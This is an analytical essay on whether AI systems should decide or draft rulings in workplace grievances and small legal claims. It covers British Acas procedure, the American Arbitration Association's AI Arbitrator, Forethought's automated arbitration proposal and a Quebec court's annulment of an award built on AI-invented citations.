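# AI systems as judges of workplace conduct and small legal disputes: legitimacy and risks

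## How workplace and small legal disputes are judged, and where AI comes in

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides a dispute or drafts the decision, whether or not a human signs it. Employers, arbitration bodies and researchers have proposed or built such systems for everyday disputes, such as an allegation of bullying by a colleague, a complaint about unpaid overtime, or a customer's demand for a refund from a builder. The sums are often too low to justify a lawyer's fee, though the result may determine whether someone keeps their job.

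Most of the newer systems run on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. This is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, so it can read a file of witness statements and write a fluent judgment on it. Whether such a program should judge anyone depends partly on who does the judging now.

### The path of a workplace complaint

A workplace dispute normally starts in an internal procedure, the employer's own process for complaints and discipline. A worker with a complaint raises a grievance, and an employer that suspects misconduct or poor work opens a disciplinary case. In Britain the standard for both is the *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes and helps to settle them. Failing to follow the Code does not in itself make an employer liable,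 but employment tribunals, which rule on workers' legal claims, take it into account. They can raise an award by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the Code, and cut it by up to 25 per cent if the worker unreasonably failed to follow it.

The worker reports the problem in writing to a manager who is not the subject of the complaint. Acas expects the investigation that follows to gather evidence from all sides and find out whether there is a case to answer. If there is, the employer tells the accused worker so in writing, normally with copies of the evidence, and calls a meeting. The accused worker can bring a colleague or a union representative, ask questions, present evidence and call witnesses. Researchers of procedural justice (how fair a procedure is, or feels, apart from who wins) use "voice" to mean this chance to give one's side before a decision is made.

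The manager who holds the hearing usually makes the finding and chooses the sanction. The British government's guide, *Taking disciplinary action against an employee*, lists the options as no action, a written warning, a final warning, demotion and dismissal. A final written warning stays in force for a set period, and further misconduct in that time can lead to dismissal. If a first offence is serious enough, the employer may give a final warning without an earlier one.

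A worker who thinks the result is unjust can appeal. In disciplinary cases, Acas recommends that different people handle the investigation, the hearing and the appeal where possible, but they may all still work for the same firm. In Acas's *Example disciplinary procedure*, a template for employers to adapt, a senior manager hears every appeal and makes the final decision. The employer is therefore both a party to the dispute and its judge at every stage. An internal procedure cannot guarantee full neutrality, which means deciding by the same rules and facts for both sides with no stake in the result, although a new manager may well have an open mind.

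In Britain, a worker who wants to take the matter outside the workplace must first notify Acas, which offers conciliation. In conciliation, as in mediation, a third party helps the two sides to settle but decides nothing. Under the rules in Acas' *How the process works*, a conciliator may explain the law and discuss how tribunals have treated similar cases, but may not tell either side how strong its case is. This early stage can last up to twelve weeks. A settlement binds both sides and closes the case. If they don't settle, the worker can go to a tribunal, where a judge decides after a public hearing.

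Other countries arrange the last steps differently. New Zealand offers free state mediation and then the Employment Relations Authority, a public body that rules on such disputes, according to business.govt.nz's *Solving problems before they escalate*. Many American workers go to arbitration, a private procedure in which a neutral third party makes a binding decision. Some must, because they work under agreements that rule out the courts. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed older research and found that such agreements covered just over 2 per cent of workers in 1992 and almost a quarter by the early 2000s.

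### Small claims and online dispute resolution

A small claim has no internal stage. In England and Wales, someone who wants a specified sum of up to £10,000 from another person or a company files a claim with the County Court. The court then sends both sides to a free mediation appointment. *Compulsory Mediation in Small Claims*, by the law firm Rollits, explains that this step became compulsory for claims issued from 22 May 2024. A judge can strike out the case of a party who fails to attend the mediation. *Preparing for the requirement to mediate in small claims* (2024), from the courts service HMCTS, recommends mediation as swifter and less stressful than a hearing.

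If the two sides do not settle, a district judge decides. The hearing is usually private and rarely takes more than a day, according to CPAG's *The tracks*, a guide for debt advisers. The winner recovers little of any lawyer's fees, so the procedure suits people who represent themselves. Before mediation became compulsory, the average wait for a hearing was 52.6 weeks (Ministry of Justice, 2023).

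Online dispute resolution (ODR) means handling a dispute wholly or mainly through a website, from filing to settlement or decision. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace it to the online trade of the mid-1990s, when buyers and sellers who lived far apart had disputes over sums too small to take to court. eBay built a tiered process with a good deal of automation for these disputes. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called technology in this role the "fourth party", which either supports or replaces the human third party. Courts later adopted ODR for small claims, traffic cases, family disputes and evictions.

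### Four jobs for an AI

An AI's role can range from supporting a human judge to replacing one. It can sort complaints, summarise evidence, draft a decision, or make the decision itself.

The software company AllVoices sells an AI tool for sorting cases when they start. In *Meet Vera, Our New AI Tool Designed to Resolve Workplace Issues*, the company lists managing cases and finding patterns in employee reports among the uses of AI, but leaves the response to a misconduct report to human judgment. *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026) covers tools whose makers say they can identify toxic managers before the human resources (HR) department hears a complaint.

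Clearbrief, an American product for writing investigation reports, turns emails, attachments and notes into timelines and draft reports, and links each statement to the page that supports it. In SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative*, its founder, Jacqueline Schafer, says the reports stop short of a conclusion and highlight where a human must supply one. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, includes Clearbrief in its start-up programme, so the account is not independent, but it contains a useful warning. An investigator might find that a manager sent a series of inappropriate emails and cite seven, when the AI has attributed two of them to the wrong sender or thread. The firm may dismiss the manager because of that report, even though no machine made the decision.

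A further step is to have an AI draft the decision. According to *AI in HR Investigations*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, an AI can draw conclusions from the evidence, recommend what the employer should do and write a proposed outcome letter. Schafer objects to letting an AI judge credibility or the outcome first, because its suggestion may influence the person who is supposed to decide.

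Reso, a platform that a Wellington company launched for New Zealand employers in September 2026, comes close to this third job. Lagonsin (2026), in *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR*, reports that it assesses a dispute against New Zealand employment law, suggests responses and next steps, and drafts communications. It covers disciplinary processes, restructuring, dismissal claims and personal grievances (workers' formal complaints against an employer). The company restricts the system to a closed body of New Zealand law and says that it checks citations against the original judgments. Its co-founder, the litigator James Wollerman, wants to give employers "a clear, upfront view of their legal position". A manager still decides, but in an internal procedure that manager both acts for the employer and judges the case. Reso helps with both roles by advising on the employer's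 legal position and drafting the letter to the worker.

AI systems that make the decision themselves are rarer. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy find that most courts still avoid AI decisions. They point to Judge.ai, an AI arbitrator that Jack Kieffaber, Kimo Gandall and Kenny McLaren built and presented in January 2025. The American Arbitration Association has since introduced its own AI Arbitrator. It is less clear how often AI makes decisions inside firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about software that wholly or partly automates a manager's tasks. Across those countries, 14 per cent reported tools for sanctioning poor performance and 23 per cent reported tools for rewarding good performance. Many such tools are not AI, and some only assist a manager, so the share of firms in which an AI alone picks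 the punishment must be smaller. Among managers who used any of the software, the most common concern, raised by 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

### Who buys the tools

The workplace products are for employers. Reso targets organisations with frequent and complex employment problems, including local governments, manufacturers, hospitals and schools. Leo HR is an AI assistant that helps employers with grievances, absence and falling performance (Lagonsin, *Leo HR launches AI assistant for workplace issues*, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing offers HR teams a platform for handling workplace disputes, and faster drafting once a case reaches a tribunal (*AI-assisted suite of employment law services*, 2026).

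Workload explains much of the demand for AI. HR Acuity's *Workplace Risk is Rising Faster Than Companies Can Respond* (2026) presents a survey of 274 American organisations with at least 1,000 employees each. In 2025 they recorded 145.5 issues per 1,000 employees and had 0.68 specialists per 1,000 employees to handle them, or roughly 214 issues per specialist. Seventy per cent of the teams had tried or adopted AI for employee relations and investigations. The most common uses were drafting investigation reports that a human must review (46 per cent) and summarising interview transcripts (45 per cent). HR Acuity sells software for this work, so it has an interest in showing that the need is growing. Even so, its figures suggest that many large American employers had by then begun using AI to draft investigation reports.

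Workers use AI too, mostly to write. Employers in HR Acuity's survey reported that staff increasingly draft complaints with it, and that the resulting cases take more effort to investigate. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders have seen an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026) warns investigators about rapid-fire correspondence and "weaponised" complaints. All of this evidence comes from employers and their advisers, who have to answer the complaints. Workers who previously couldn't set out a grievance clearly might see the same change as progress.

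### Legitimacy, and a case about three messages

A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy if people believe it has the right to decide, and actual legitimacy if it does have that right. For example, a tenant and a landlord might take a dispute over a deposit to a private adjudicator, who listens patiently to both, explains the result kindly and rules for the landlord. The tenant accepts this as a fair hearing before a proper judge, not knowing that the adjudicator and the landlord own a business together. Conversely, a judge with full legal authority and no tie to either side may be so curt that the loser is convinced the court had no right to decide. Surveys and experiments that ask people how fair a procedure felt measure only perceived legitimacy. Someone would have to investigate the adjudicator's business interests to learn whether the adjudicator should have taken the tenant's case.

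In an invented workplace case, a worker writes three hostile messages in a longer thread, and the employer gives the worker a final written warning over them. The worker disputes the warning, and the employer submits only those three messages as evidence.

There are three main views on whether an AI should judge a case like this. The first is that AI arbiters widen access to fair hearings, because they are cheap and fast and many people now get no neutral hearing. The second is that a human must make the decision, however much the machine helps. The third is that AI arbiters will serve whoever controls them, which in most workplaces means the employer. The first two are compatible. Mpedi and Marwala (2025), in *Justice in the Digital Age*, expect AI to reduce backlogs and costs in South African labour disputes but still want a human in the loop. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do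 people accept a verdict because they had a fair hearing or because they won, and would they see a hearing before a machine as fair? Has online dispute resolution brought in people who would otherwise have given up? Can an AI judge detect that a record is incomplete, and does its verdict change when one side simply argues better? When the AI gets a case wrong, how often does the human reviewer notice?

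## The case for AI arbiters

Supporters of AI arbiters start with the disputes that never reach a hearing because a hearing costs too much. If a builder owes a tiler $6,000 and the tiler has an even chance of winning, the claim is worth about $3,000 on average. A $4,000 hearing isn't worth paying for, so the tiler gives up. If an AI arbiter reduced the cost to $2,500, the claim would be just worth bringing. The builder would also have more reason to pay the next tiler on time, because a hearing would be a real threat.

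Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, made the case for AI arbiters as head of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that runs private arbitrations. In the AAA podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, she says that many parties cannot afford to resolve their disputes and often give up on them. *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the AAA's website by a supporter of the experiment, argues that small, simple cases clog the courts because each one needs a human judge. It says more people would get a decision if both sides could opt for an immediate one from an AI, but that somebody must first prove that AI judges reach the right results.

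Critics reply that cheaper procedures may deliver worse justice. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of two tiers, with human deliberation for high-value disputes and AI-driven procedures for the rest. Supporters can accept this and still point out that some claimants would otherwise have had no hearing at all. This is a good answer for people who would have given up, but it doesn't help those who would have had a full hearing before a human and now get the cheaper procedure instead.

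### Tired judges and unread files

Human judges also make mistakes. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that McCormack, while on the Michigan court, reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on part of a case. An AI judge would make mistakes too, but a heavy caseload would not leave it short of time.

Frank Rossi, the AAA's chief operating officer, says in the association's podcast that people tune out when a speaker drones on, whereas an AI will take in the whole argument. McCormack adds that some judges get "hangry". Their co-host, Zach Abramowitz, cites a study in which Israeli judges granted parole more often soon after a meal. Other researchers have disputed that study because the cases did not come up in random order, so hunger may explain less of the pattern than it seems.

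Even if an AI is more consistent than a group of judges, it can repeat the same error. A careless judge harms the people whose cases they hear, while a flaw in widely used software could affect every case of a certain kind. But it is easier to test one program on a thousand old cases than to test a thousand judges.

McCormack gives most weight to an AI's ability to check whether it has understood each side. It can restate a party's claims, evidence and legal arguments, and ask whether the summary is correct. She says that courts could never do this at the volume they handle, and that people who feel heard will accept a loss and still trust the system more. A large body of research addresses that last claim. Whatever that research shows, the check lets a party correct a misreading before it affects the result.

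An AI can also write out its reasons in every case, however small, so a losing party can check them for a missed document or a misread clause. The reasons are less useful as a record of how the AI reached its decision, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match its actual process.

### How the AAA's AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. It takes construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. It is a series of AI agents, programs that each do part of the work. The procedure described below follows the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, with some details from the AAA's user page, *AI Arbitrator*.

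1. The claimant files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the AI procedure. The respondent has ten working days to agree as well. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the fee. Where the parties' contract already calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.
2. The claimant submits a statement, evidence and any legal authorities within ten working days. The respondent has ten more to answer, and the claimant another ten to reply. A counterclaim costs a further $2,500 and can add one more reply. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator will consider anything outside these submissions.
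3. The software extracts each claim, the elements that the party must prove, the supporting evidence and the legal arguments.
4. It shows each party what it has extracted and asks, in McCormack's words, "Did I get it right?" The parties can correct the summaries. They then comment on an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
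5. The software summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, then analyses them. The arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis. It then drafts an award with brief reasons, which can cover damages, lawyers' fees and who pays the costs.
6. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final award. This is due five working days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

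The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any interest or relationship that could raise doubts about their impartiality, and the AAA replaces them if a party objects on grounds such as bias. After the award, a party has ten working days to ask for corrections to clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider who should have won.

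The AAA describes the AI's role in two ways. Its user page says that the tool does not decide cases and mainly analyses and summarises. Under its rules, both parties consent to let the AI make a "preliminary decision". Either way, the software produces the first complete answer to who should win. The parties never see that draft or the analysis behind it, so they cannot tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the award or barely changed it. Gorer worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of a machine's output. The supporter on the AAA's website expects them to be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment, a hope that researchers can test.

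### Training, savings and cases so far

According to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the training set consists of arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases. Rossi says the association chose construction because it handles thousands of construction cases a year, including hundreds on documents alone, and because arbitrators in that field were willing to help.

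An AI system can learn from past awards how experienced arbitrators reason about a late delivery or a defective wall, but it can also pick up their habits. Gorer points out that if arbitrators have consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, an AI may reproduce that preference in its drafts. Outsiders would find it hard to check for this because most awards are confidential.

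All the savings figures come from the AAA. Its user page claims that the AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20–25 per cent faster and 35–45 per cent more cheaply, while the FAQ on the same page gives the cost saving as "35% or greater". Around the time of the launch, the law firm Gowling WLG reported wider AAA estimates of 20–35 per cent for time and 30–50 per cent for cost. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association also told reporters that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the time saving claimed on its website.

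The procedural deadlines are a reason for some caution about the faster figure. If both sides use all their time and there is no counterclaim, the deadlines add up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, not counting the stage for comments on the summaries. The parties would have to file early to finish within 45 calendar days.

A more basic problem is that the savings must come from tests or projections, since nobody could yet have compared finished AI cases with ordinary ones. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026. In February, Faegre Drinker had already attributed the same savings to "early testing".

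In *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview The Verge published in February 2026, McCormack spoke of one case on the docket. Quinn Emanuel partly blames the slow start on the need for both parties to agree. Rossi had foreseen some reluctance. Soon after the launch, he said he didn't know that anybody wanted to be the first user, although he would frame the first award.

At the launch, the AAA promised to add other industries, kinds of cases and larger claims. In spring 2026 the law firm Dechert still expected new types of dispute to be added later that year, but could not say which. As of December 2026 there appears to be no later public count of awards and no confirmed new case type. McCormack has said that the association let John Choi, an academic at Washington University, test the system for a white paper. Until results from real cases are available, the AI Arbitrator is better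 evidence that an established institution will offer such a service than that the service works.

The AAA has also built a Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding mock decision from one party's submission. Quinn Emanuel reports that the association hopes this will ease doubts before parties commit to a real case. The simulator would also let a well-funded party rehearse its arguments on software closely related to the actual AI arbitrator before the other side has filed anything.

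### Forethought's "arbitrarily easy arbitration"

The AAA has fitted AI into an existing kind of arbitration. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, imagines a more ambitious use. It argues that the risk of an expensive dispute prevents many agreements. A designer in Manila may turn down a small job for a stranger in Oslo because neither could afford to enforce the contract. If a neutral decision cost almost nothing, they could work together.

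Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of a February 2026 series, describes a process that begins before any dispute arises. The parties accept a standard contract clause that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator with a reputation for fairness. The system reads their contract, asks them to confirm its interpretation, and can point out unclear or unenforceable terms. A designer and a client might learn at this stage that they disagree about what "finished" means.

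If a dispute arises, the system collects documents, messages and transaction records from the platforms the parties use. It interviews each side and takes further evidence through private channels that let it verify the material. It then models how the case looks from several viewpoints, including legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own position. Where these conflict, it simulates a debate between them. Finally, it decides what is fairest and gives detailed reasons.

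Remedies can be automatic. If the client has paid the fee into escrow, an account that neither side controls until the job is done, the system can release the money to the designer. It can add a small penalty when a party has very probably submitted fraudulent evidence. A dissatisfied party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for review by human auditors, and can ultimately go to court. Forethought expects people to need human review only rarely, and its proposal relies on audits of a sample of cases to keep the system trustworthy.

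Forethought believes language models can already do basic versions of every step up to the written reasons, but doubts that their judgement is good enough for high stakes. It says they cannot yet handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and that the full version would need a level of verifiable neutrality that nobody can provide today. People would also need to be very confident that the system was impartial before they let its decisions bind them on anything important, and those decisions would have little force unless courts recognised them or the contract was self-enforcing.

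Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes disputes, or with disputes that take place wholly online, where the source of evidence is easier to establish. It also proposes a pilot in which an AI reaches its own conclusions on real cases while the ordinary procedure decides them.

In a workplace, the private channels could protect a trade secret or a frightened witness, but they could also leave a worker accused of bullying unable to answer a statement that only the adjudicator has read. Acas tells British employers to give accused workers the evidence before the hearing so that they can answer it. The AAA's procedure is more conventional here, with each side filing a response to the other's case.

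### The argument from consent

Two neighbours can settle a quarrel over a fence by asking a mutual friend or tossing a coin, and hardly anyone would think a court should stop them. Arbitration rests on the same freedom. If two firms trust a program more than any human arbitrator they can afford, they only have to agree to use it, without proving to anyone else that it is better than a judge.

American law gives this argument some support. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically enforces agreements and awards according to their terms, but she thinks enforcement would be questionable if no human signed the award. Rossi expects that some parties may eventually agree to do without the human, and he thinks opting in should make them comfortable that the result is enforceable. The law firm Akin Gump argues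 in *International Arbitration* that even with a human in place, consent lowers the risk of a loser claiming that the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI, though courts abroad may still hesitate to enforce the award.

Consent gives a decision-maker a right to decide, which is a large part of actual legitimacy, but it does not make the decision accurate. If two neighbours agree to settle a boundary dispute by coin toss, their agreement does not make the toss more likely to find the true boundary, so a coin toss is a poor method if they want the correct answer.

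For consent to count for much, the parties must also know what they are choosing and have a tolerable alternative. A firm considering the AI Arbitrator can read the rules but has no record of past awards to study. If it refuses, it can still go to a human arbitrator, though that takes more time and money. Having that good alternative makes the AAA's opt-in meaningful, and may also explain why so few have taken it up.

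### From two building firms to a worker and an employer

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) expects its tool eventually to handle consumer and employment disputes, Bloomberg Government reports. But the AAA says in its fact sheet that the tool is "not yet" suited to complex or subjective cases (AAA, 2025), and many workplace complaints are both.

*AI not ready for complex conciliation processes, experts warn* (Stephens, 2025) reports that Acas, in Britain, also wants to use AI to resolve employment disputes more quickly, ahead of an expected surge in conflicts. As the headline indicates, experts doubt that AI is ready for complex disputes. Acas's plan differs from the AAA's because a conciliator does not decide disputes. An AI that explained the law or passed offers between the sides would fit the present rules for conciliators, but one that predicted who would win would not. A worker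 could refuse any settlement the AI proposed, but a worker without a lawyer might take the proposal as an official view of what the claim is worth.

The evidence is different in a workplace. Two building firms usually each have the contract, the invoices and the emails. The supporter on the AAA's website sees the absence of live witnesses as an advantage because the AI never has to judge who is credible. But a bullying complaint may depend on credibility, when two people give opposite accounts of a conversation that no one else heard. Forethought says AI systems cannot yet handle this kind of conflict over real events.

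Under the AAA's procedure, the software could perfectly summarise the employer's evidence against the worker given a final written warning over three hostile messages, and the employer would confirm the summary. The worker could file the rest of the thread only with access to it, and an employer can close an account in a minute. Asking each side whether the software summarised its submission correctly will catch a misreading, but it won't recover a message that neither side submitted.

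The cost argument also changes inside a firm. An internal hearing is normally free to the worker, so a $2,500 fee would be a new barrier, and it would be at least as much as a claim for a few weeks' unpaid overtime is worth. The employer could pay the fee, but then one party would be funding the judge. Most workers lack a neutral hearing inside a firm, and a cheaper decision does not provide one unless the decider is independent of the employer.

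The two situations differ most in consent. A builder who turns down the AI gets an ordinary arbitrator, while a worker who turns it down may be judged by the manager who brought the charge, or by that manager's boss. Parties can also agree to the AI Arbitrator in advance by contract, and someone who needs a job is poorly placed to refuse that clause. Lawyers who represent workers already see American employment arbitration as tilted towards employers, according to Bloomberg Government. Supporters of AI arbiters and those who expect employers to control them have a central dispute over whether signing such a contract amounts to real consent.

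A narrower version of the case does apply to small firms. In a firm of twelve people, the owner may have investigated the complaint, held the hearing and chosen the sanction, leaving nobody else to hear an appeal. An AI arbiter run by an outside body might be the first decision-maker with no tie to the owner. The worker could choose it after the dispute had begun, see all the employer's evidence, and keep the right to go to a tribunal. The American Arbitration Association's rules already allow parties to agree at the start on an advisory award, which neither can cite as evidence in any other case. A similar arrangement would let the worker try the AI without giving up other options.

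Employers could test AI arbitration before relying on it. Forethought suggests trying it on an organisation's internal disputes. Its idea of a parallel pilot would suit grievance appeals, with the AI's answer kept separate from the human's until both were final. Agreement would not prove that either answer was right, since both might be based on the same incomplete file. Disagreements would be more useful, because each would give someone a reason to look for the missing messages.

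## The case for a human decision-maker

Suppose 1,000 workers are accused of misconduct, and 500 of them are innocent. Managers would wrongly punish 50 of the innocent workers, and an AI arbiter would wrongly punish 30. Some people would still want a human to decide, because they think anyone accused of misconduct is owed a human decision-maker. That choice would lead to 20 more wrongful punishments, which they would have to justify to the workers punished.

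According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some right to human review of important AI decisions. The arguments for such a right come mostly from legal philosophy, and some justify having a human judge much better than others.

### Taking part in the decision

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who also worked as a labour arbitrator, distinguished adjudication from other ways of settling a question by how people take part. People vote in elections and bargain over contracts, while in adjudication each side presents proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in its favour. Fuller thought this participation loses its meaning if the judge is insane, bribed or hopelessly prejudiced, since no argument could then change the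 result.

Fuller had human judges in mind, but his test is whether the judge is open to argument. Software that predicts misconduct from log-in times and past warnings would fail it if it reached its answer before the worker said anything, even if it were right 99 times in 100. A language model that reads the worker's statement, and changes its answer when the statement gives it good reason to, might pass.

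Defenders of human judges reply that people address an argument to someone who can understand it, and a language model may only react to it. Experiments can test whether a model's reactions match those of a good judge, and if they matched in every case, it is hard to say what the worker would have lost as a participant.

A much older legal rule, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), has a similar purpose. Each party must know the case against them and have a real chance to answer it before the decision. An AI arbiter could follow this rule by sending each side the other's evidence, and a human manager who didn't share the evidence would break it.

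The rule also requires the person who decides to hear the worker directly. A worker might spend an hour explaining the messages to one manager, only for a director who has never met the worker to choose the sanction from a one-page note.

### Being treated as someone with a view

Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a view of their own conduct. A hearing respects their dignity by letting them present that view.

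The worker who wrote the three messages might want to say that the colleague had mocked their stammer all week. On Waldron's account, the worker was owed the chance to say this even if the employer would still give the same final warning. An AI that could predict the right sanction without asking the worker would not provide that chance.

This explains why there should be a hearing, but to show that a human must hold it, one must also assume that only a person can pay attention to another person's view. Many people will find that obvious. Telling someone why you lost your temper is a moral exchange, and they may feel that typing it into a program is not. Others will say that the employer shows respect or contempt through the whole procedure, including how carefully it chose and tested the program. A human decision-maker can also show contempt, for example by nodding through an employee's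 explanation while reading emails.

### Someone to answer for it

When a manager dismisses a worker, the worker, an appeal panel or a tribunal can ask why. If the reasons are bad, colleagues can blame the manager, and the employer can stop giving the manager cases to hear.

Quebec's courts rely heavily on this argument. In August 2026 the chief judges of its four groups of courts signed guidelines, published as the Superior Court of Quebec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines state that generative AI has neither judgment nor conscience and that nobody can hold it to account. They advise judges not to use it to weigh evidence, decide who wins or write the reasons. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that work on the guidelines became more urgent after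 a newspaper found references to non-existent case law in a judge's decision. The guidelines are recommendations for judges and do not cover arbitrators or employers.

Under the guidelines, a judge may also use AI to summarise who wrote what and in which order, if the judge checks the summary against the source. Only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. In the case of the hostile messages, an AI could put the whole thread in order, but picking out three messages as the ones that matter would be part of judging.

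An AI arbiter can answer any number of questions about its decision, but its answers may not describe how it reached that decision. An employer can switch it off, but it has no reputation or job to lose, so blaming it achieves little. Supporters of AI arbiters can instead hold responsible the people who chose, built and tested the system. Those people can answer for its general quality, but they never considered the individual worker's case and may be unable to say why that worker lost.

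Asking a human to sign each decision does not necessarily solve this. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the agency investigates the discrepancy. The referee's name is on the ruling either way, but the plan makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing.

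### *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute over a health-services contract because it found that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before this one.

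Centre de Santé Osman provided residential care for adults under contract to a public health body in Montreal, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had received no payment although several of its beds were officially available. The health body refused in 2021. Under the contract, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

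The two sides chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names in the agreement. In July 2025 he held a half-day hearing on whether the claim had been brought too late. A month later he ruled that it had and dismissed it without considering whether Osman was owed the money.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that the 90-day limit was unlawful, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court hearing such a request cannot decide the case again, even if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The Court of Appeal had also upheld a contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim, so a careful arbitrator could have reached the same result.

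The second ground was that the award relied on sources that did not exist. It quoted a legal scholar's article that nobody could find. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, also count four invented decisions and a real one about a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, which the award presented as a limit set by contract. Three of the invented decisions carried the reference numbers of unrelated cases. These were the only authorities the arbitrator used to support his own legal reasoning, and the others appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

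The judgment mentions no admission that the arbitrator used AI. Santé Québec argued that, without expert evidence, the court should not conclude that he had. The judge answered that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that the invented legal sources were enough to show that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

The court gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not do this. The parties chose a particular person and can expect that person to decide. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret. Writing out the reasons for a decision is part of making it, since a judge often discovers only while writing that a first impression was wrong. The court tied these points to the maxim "he who decides must hear". An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, but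 must remain responsible for the reasons for the decision.

Osman and ARIHQ had originally complained that the arbitrator denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that complaint in court. The legal ground for annulment was that he had not followed the agreed procedure, and the maxim helped to explain why that procedure required him to decide in person. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, gives the maxim a slightly larger role, treating it as the basis of the ruling.

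Justice Sheehan also limited the ruling. An award does not fail merely because the arbitrator used AI to help draft it or made a citation error. A court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the false authorities were central, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have changed the arbitrator's mind. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. No appeal appears to have been reported as of December 2026.

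I'm not sure the evidence fully supports the finding of delegation. An arbitrator could reach his own decision, ask an AI for cases that support it, and fail to check them. That would be a serious lapse, but the decision would still be his. The court would presumably answer that an arbitrator who leaves all the legal reasoning to an AI has delegated part of the decision.

An arbitrator who copied an AI draft with accurate citations would be much harder to catch. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell. As AI tools invent fewer sources, courts will lose the kind of evidence that decided this case, while arbitrators may delegate to AI more often.

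The case also gives less support to a general right to a human judge than it first seems to, because the ruling protects the parties' choice of judge. Osman and ARIHQ had agreed to a human arbitrator and did not get his decision. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* points out that parties could instead agree to give some or all of the decision to an AI, as users of the American Arbitration Association's system partly do. It would then be very hard for them to have the award annulled on this ground.

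### Replies from supporters of AI judges

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that AI judges should be assessed by their results. He proposes that expert evaluators compare opinions written by an AI and by human judges without knowing which are which. If the AI's opinions are at least as persuasive as an average judge's, he sees good reason to let it judge. In his view, it wouldn't matter whether the AI understands the case as a person does, just as a patient may not care whether a program that reliably diagnoses cancer is "really" intelligent.

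This is a sensible reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal judge. However, a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. Evaluators who saw only the three hostile messages might admire a judgment they would reject after reading the rest of the thread. The test also doesn't address most of Waldron's argument, because a worker might receive a well-written judgment without having had the chance to explain.

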